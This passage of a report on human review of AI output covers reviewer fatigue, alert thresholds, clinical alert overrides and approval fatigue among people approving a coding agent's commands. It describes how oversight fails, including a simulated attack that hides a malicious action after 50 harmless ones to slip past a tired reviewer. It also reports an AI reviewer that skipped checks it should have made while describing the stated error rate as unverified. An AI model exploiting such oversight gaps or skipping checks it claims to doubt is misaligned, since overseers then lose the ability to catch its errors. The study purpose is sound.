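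They also rejected 13% of genuine alerts instead of 9%. Nobody knows how many of those test-takers had cheated, so the extra rejections could be mistakes or improvements. The two rounds were also five months apart and used different sessions, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the change.

In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the study, Ortmann Lee (2026) said that these proctors consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks. Ortmann Lee doesn't explain how the checks worked, but if they contained few AI errors, proctors could have scored that high while missing many of those errors.

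Pausing the proctors would probably have achieved little. They failed to reject half of the fake alerts under ordinary conditions, and the likely remedy was a clearer instruction. The fake alerts also revealed a bias that rest probably wouldn't fix. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about American, Canadian and French test-takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test-takers. The groups were small (25 and 28 people), but the difference was statistically significant.

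### Faster signals

Response times and runs of approvals are available immediately and easy to collect, but they are much weaker evidence of accuracy. An alarm for reviewers who speed up would have flagged the English mammogram readers, who took 25% less time per case by the end of a long session while their overall accuracy improved. A minimum time is more informative than a trend, because someone who approves a 50-page file in ten seconds hasn't read it, whatever their usual speed.

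A long run of approvals may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, or that the AI has been right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 20 cases in a row about 12% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row 37% of the time. A run of approvals is therefore the weakest evidence of a reviewer not checking when the AI is highly accurate.

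Signals this weak can justify offering a reviewer a break, which does little harm if the signals are wrong. The organisation could also send that reviewer more seeded cases, but such weak signals don't justify taking anyone off the work.

### Offering a pause without a penalty

A pause can easily become a punishment. If reviewers are paid per case, they lose income during a pause. If their queue keeps growing, they have to work faster when they return. And if only people with poor results get breaks, everyone will know that a break is a sign of poor results. A pause remains a nudge only if it is paid, someone else takes the waiting cases, and the reviewer can decline it without giving a reason.

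The simplest way to avoid singling people out is to offer everyone breaks on the same schedule and let them take extra ones when they wish. If the organisation also uses individual triggers, it can send the same message to some reviewers at random and tell everyone it does this. "You've been reviewing for 90 minutes. Would you like a break?" is easier to accept than "Your accuracy has dropped", which may not be true. The organisation should keep the data behind the message out of appraisals, or reviewers will start pacing their clicks to avoid triggering a message.

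An organisation may sometimes have to require a pause or reassign a reviewer rather than just offer these options, for example when the reviewer misses dangerous errors in repeated tests. This is a management decision, not a nudge, so the reviewer should be able to see the evidence and challenge it.

Rotation can also protect skills. English breast screening requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and to take an annual test. A reader who always saw an AI's verdict could meet that minimum with little practice at judging alone. A published rota that gives every reviewer regular periods of unaided work would provide that practice without singling anyone out. Reviewers' scores on seeded cases during those periods would show whether their own judgment was getting worse.

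## Deciding when and how often to interrupt a reviewer

Second-look prompts, evidence requests and offers of a break all interrupt the reviewer, who can give proper attention to only a limited number of them. An organisation therefore has to decide which cases warrant an interruption.

Doctors override most of their software's alerts, and people supervising AI agents approve nearly everything. Sending fewer, more specific alerts probably helps, but fatigue is only part of the problem. In a large test of people approving an AI agent's commands, even those who had seen few prompts missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Software can also learn when to advise people, which has improved accuracy in experiments. Some versions rely on information that employers don't have, or on personal data that reviewers may not want their employers to collect.

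### How more alerts can catch fewer errors

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Software estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong and alerts the reviewer when that score passes a threshold. With a high threshold, it flags 100 cases, including 50 of the errors, while a low threshold increases this to 1,000 cases, including 80 of the errors.

The low threshold catches more errors if reviewers examine every alert properly. But only 8% of its alerts are right, compared with half for the high threshold, and reviewers who learn this will start dismissing them. The table assumes that reviewers take 90% of alerts seriously with the high threshold and 50% with the low one, and that they always recognise an error when they do.

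| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI errors among them | 50 | 80 |
| Alerts that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Alerts taken seriously | 90% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 45 | 40 |

With the low threshold, reviewers now get ten times as many alerts and catch fewer errors. They would catch more errors than before only if they took over 56% of those alerts seriously.

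The same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms occurs in real software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automatic checks on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first check alone would stop about ten more of them than the two checks together, but it would also block about 800 more harmless actions. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

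Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions and allowed the rest, 42% got through.

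This result follows from a rate of tiring that Turan assumed rather than measured. The rate is also severe, because the simulated reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 cases, whereas the English mammogram readers showed no clear drop in cancers found after 200. The simulation shows that sending everything to a person can be less safe, but it does not show how many alerts are too many.

### Alert fatigue in clinics

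Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from clinical decision support, software that warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations or reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49–96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports an override rate of 63.8% for 102,887 alerts in one emergency department.

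An override isn't always a mistake or a sign of inattention. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 59.6% of 1,243 cases. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. Many of them had probably taken the alert seriously.

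Clinicians override alerts less when the alerts tell them something useful. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, and the rate showed no clear trend from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of alerts about patients who had been prescribed such a drug before, but the published counts imply that they overrode about 4% of the other alerts. A clinician may see little reason to worry about a drug that the patient has already taken safely.

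Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care between 2010 and 2013.

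The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But their acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time.

If extra reminders caused the whole drop, clinicians would accept the most reminders per visit when they received about three. A second reminder would raise the number accepted by 40% and a third would raise it by another 5%, but a fourth would lower it by 7%. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit, so many clinics may already have been past that point.

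However, the study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders also have different patients. Ancker and colleagues cite conflicting earlier findings. A review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate, but in another study responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. Removing repeats seems a sensible first step under either explanation, because they made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that a typical clinician received.

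### Approval fatigue in people supervising AI agents

AI agents work in many steps and often ask a person's permission before a risky one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that supervising AI for long periods weakens the skills that good supervision requires. Their paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI developers Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

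Anthropic gave the approval rate for Claude Code as 93% in an earlier post and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so neither these rates nor any other long run of approvals proves that people are inattentive.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with an AI agent, and once per session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

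Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and fewer prompts alone would not fix them. The testers may have been unusually careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its own product.

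The two kinds of check overlapped almost completely. The automatic check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers rejected only six of those, so as a second check they would have caught about 5% of what the first one missed.

People who get too many prompts may also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

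An attacker could also exploit approval fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents act alone within set limits, using software for checks that need no judgment, and grouping related actions into one review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan, although they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

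Anthropic has made the automatic check the default for many users. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the person for approval.

### When a check is worth its cost

The right number of alerts also depends on what a check costs. At the costs assumed in *Counting the Bandages*, described earlier, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. At those costs, the organisation should lower the alert threshold only until the next alert has a 4.5% chance of being right. In the example of 10,000 cases, lowering the threshold adds 900 alerts, of which only 30 (3.3%) are right. Most of these added alerts aren't worth a full check, even though 8% of all alerts at the low threshold are right.

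The paper also models a reviewer who can stop partway through. The longer the reviewer looks, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less. Let $q$ be the share of drafts that contain an error, $\kappa$ the average time needed to find one, $R$ the time to fix it and $c$ the time it wastes if missed. The best checking time is

$$V^*=\kappa\,\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

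Checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, which is about 0.85% with $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$ minutes. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain errors, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because reducing that rate further would take more time than it saves. In this model, a better AI makes the reviewer faster but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its error rate falls below 0.85%. This result is only approximate under other assumptions about how quickly reviewers find errors.

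The paper's experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. In one part, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the AI reviewer was told this, it checked every draft at least partly and let no errors through. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 drafts, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

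The instructions also gave the AI reviewer the cost of each check and each missed error, so it could compare them. People seldom know these costs, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. Still, the physicians in the heart-sound trial also trusted a stated accuracy figure that was badly out of date.

### Specific flags and general risk scores

An alert takes less work to check if it specifies what might be wrong. The SNAP simulation compared two ways of choosing food-benefit cases to check before payment. One was a risk score, which estimates how likely a case is to contain an error somewhere, based on features such as income and household size. The other was an AI flag, which points to a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

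From October 2027, US states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions that started at or above this level.

| Review based on | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Both | 26 |

Flags alone did worst because they can't reveal income that an applicant never reported. The combined method first checks the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, then searches the unflagged cases. Where this method and risk scores alone both reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

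*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes much of this advantage. It allows reviewers five minutes to check each flag and assumes that 80% of flags are right and that reviewers correct 80% of the errors flagged, which works out to about eight minutes per correction. Searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting an error if there is one. Each correction would therefore take 20 minutes even if every part searched contained an error, and 100 minutes if one in five did.

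The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption tested, including slower flag checks and better risk scores. But nobody has built and tested the AI that would produce these flags. If far fewer than 80% of its flags were right, reviewers might start dismissing them, and the simulation doesn't account for this alert fatigue.

### Learning when to advise

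A system can learn from past decisions when advice is likely to help, instead of applying the same threshold to every reviewer. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break their release terms. After each participant gave an initial estimate, the system predicted whether an algorithm's estimate would be more accurate, and showed it only if so. The researchers had trained the system on 6,250 earlier estimates by other people.

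Scores in the table can range from 0 to 1, with larger errors penalised more heavily. The last column shows how often people adopted the algorithm's exact estimate when it differed from theirs.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the system predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
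| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

Choosing when to advise worked only slightly better than always advising, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people using the learned system wrongly gave that label to 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% when people always saw advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%, so whether the learned system is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse.

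People followed advice more readily when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". The effect was almost as strong when the advice came at random, but people in that group scored lower than people who always saw it. Showing advice less often therefore seems to make people more likely to follow it without making them better at judging it.

The learned system also gave less advice as people's initial estimates got closer to the algorithm's. A similar reduction could suit practised reviewers, such as the fact-checkers who eventually stopped benefiting from the AI's quotations.

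### Adapting to a particular person

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the form of help to both the person and the case. Participants chose between two exercise plans for a fictional client. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. The researchers used reinforcement learning on records from 142 earlier participants to find which choices led to the best results. They trained some versions to maximise correct answers and others to maximise what people learned.

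In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the versions trained for accuracy did better than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 75% with this help, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. Training for learning beat training for accuracy only among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, and only in the first experiment.

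The accuracy result is too favourable to expect in practice, because the system had access to whether the AI was wrong on each question, so it could withhold help when the AI was wrong and recommend an answer when the AI was right. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which was a much poorer guide in the routing studies.

The best time to advise also depends on how rushed people are. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles about medicines for aliens, with help from an AI that was about 70% accurate. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were faster than those who answered first, and similarly accurate, but they followed more of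 the AI's wrong or second-best answers. Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or over-reliance.

Time pressure also seemed to remove the scarcity effect. Swaroop and colleagues found that, without timers, people relied more on the AI's wrong answers when they saw its advice only some of the time. They found no significant difference when timers were used.

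In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly. A system might therefore identify these reviewers better from their past decisions than from their personality, and ask those who over-rely most to answer before they see the AI's verdict. The researchers suggest this kind of adaptation but did not test it.

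### The objection to profiling reviewers

A system that adapts to each reviewer has to record how that person works. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking signs of weak supervision, such as faster reviews, fewer overrides and missed test errors, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know what the system measures might also game it, for example by opening documents without reading them.

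A reviewer also can't easily change or contest a personality score. If the system gives someone extra prompts because a questionnaire suggests they dislike hard thinking, they may reasonably feel insulted. If the system hid that reason, the prompts would also fail the visible-reason test.

The employer can avoid much of this by adapting interruptions to the case instead of the person. Noti and Chen's system kept no profile of the person. It used only the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's initial estimate for that case, and still did better than always giving advice. Nobody has shown how much accuracy a profile would add in real work.

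If an employer does use a reviewer's personal records, it could show them only to that reviewer and let the reviewer choose how often the software sends prompts. But reviewers who rely too much on the AI may be the least likely to ask for more prompts.
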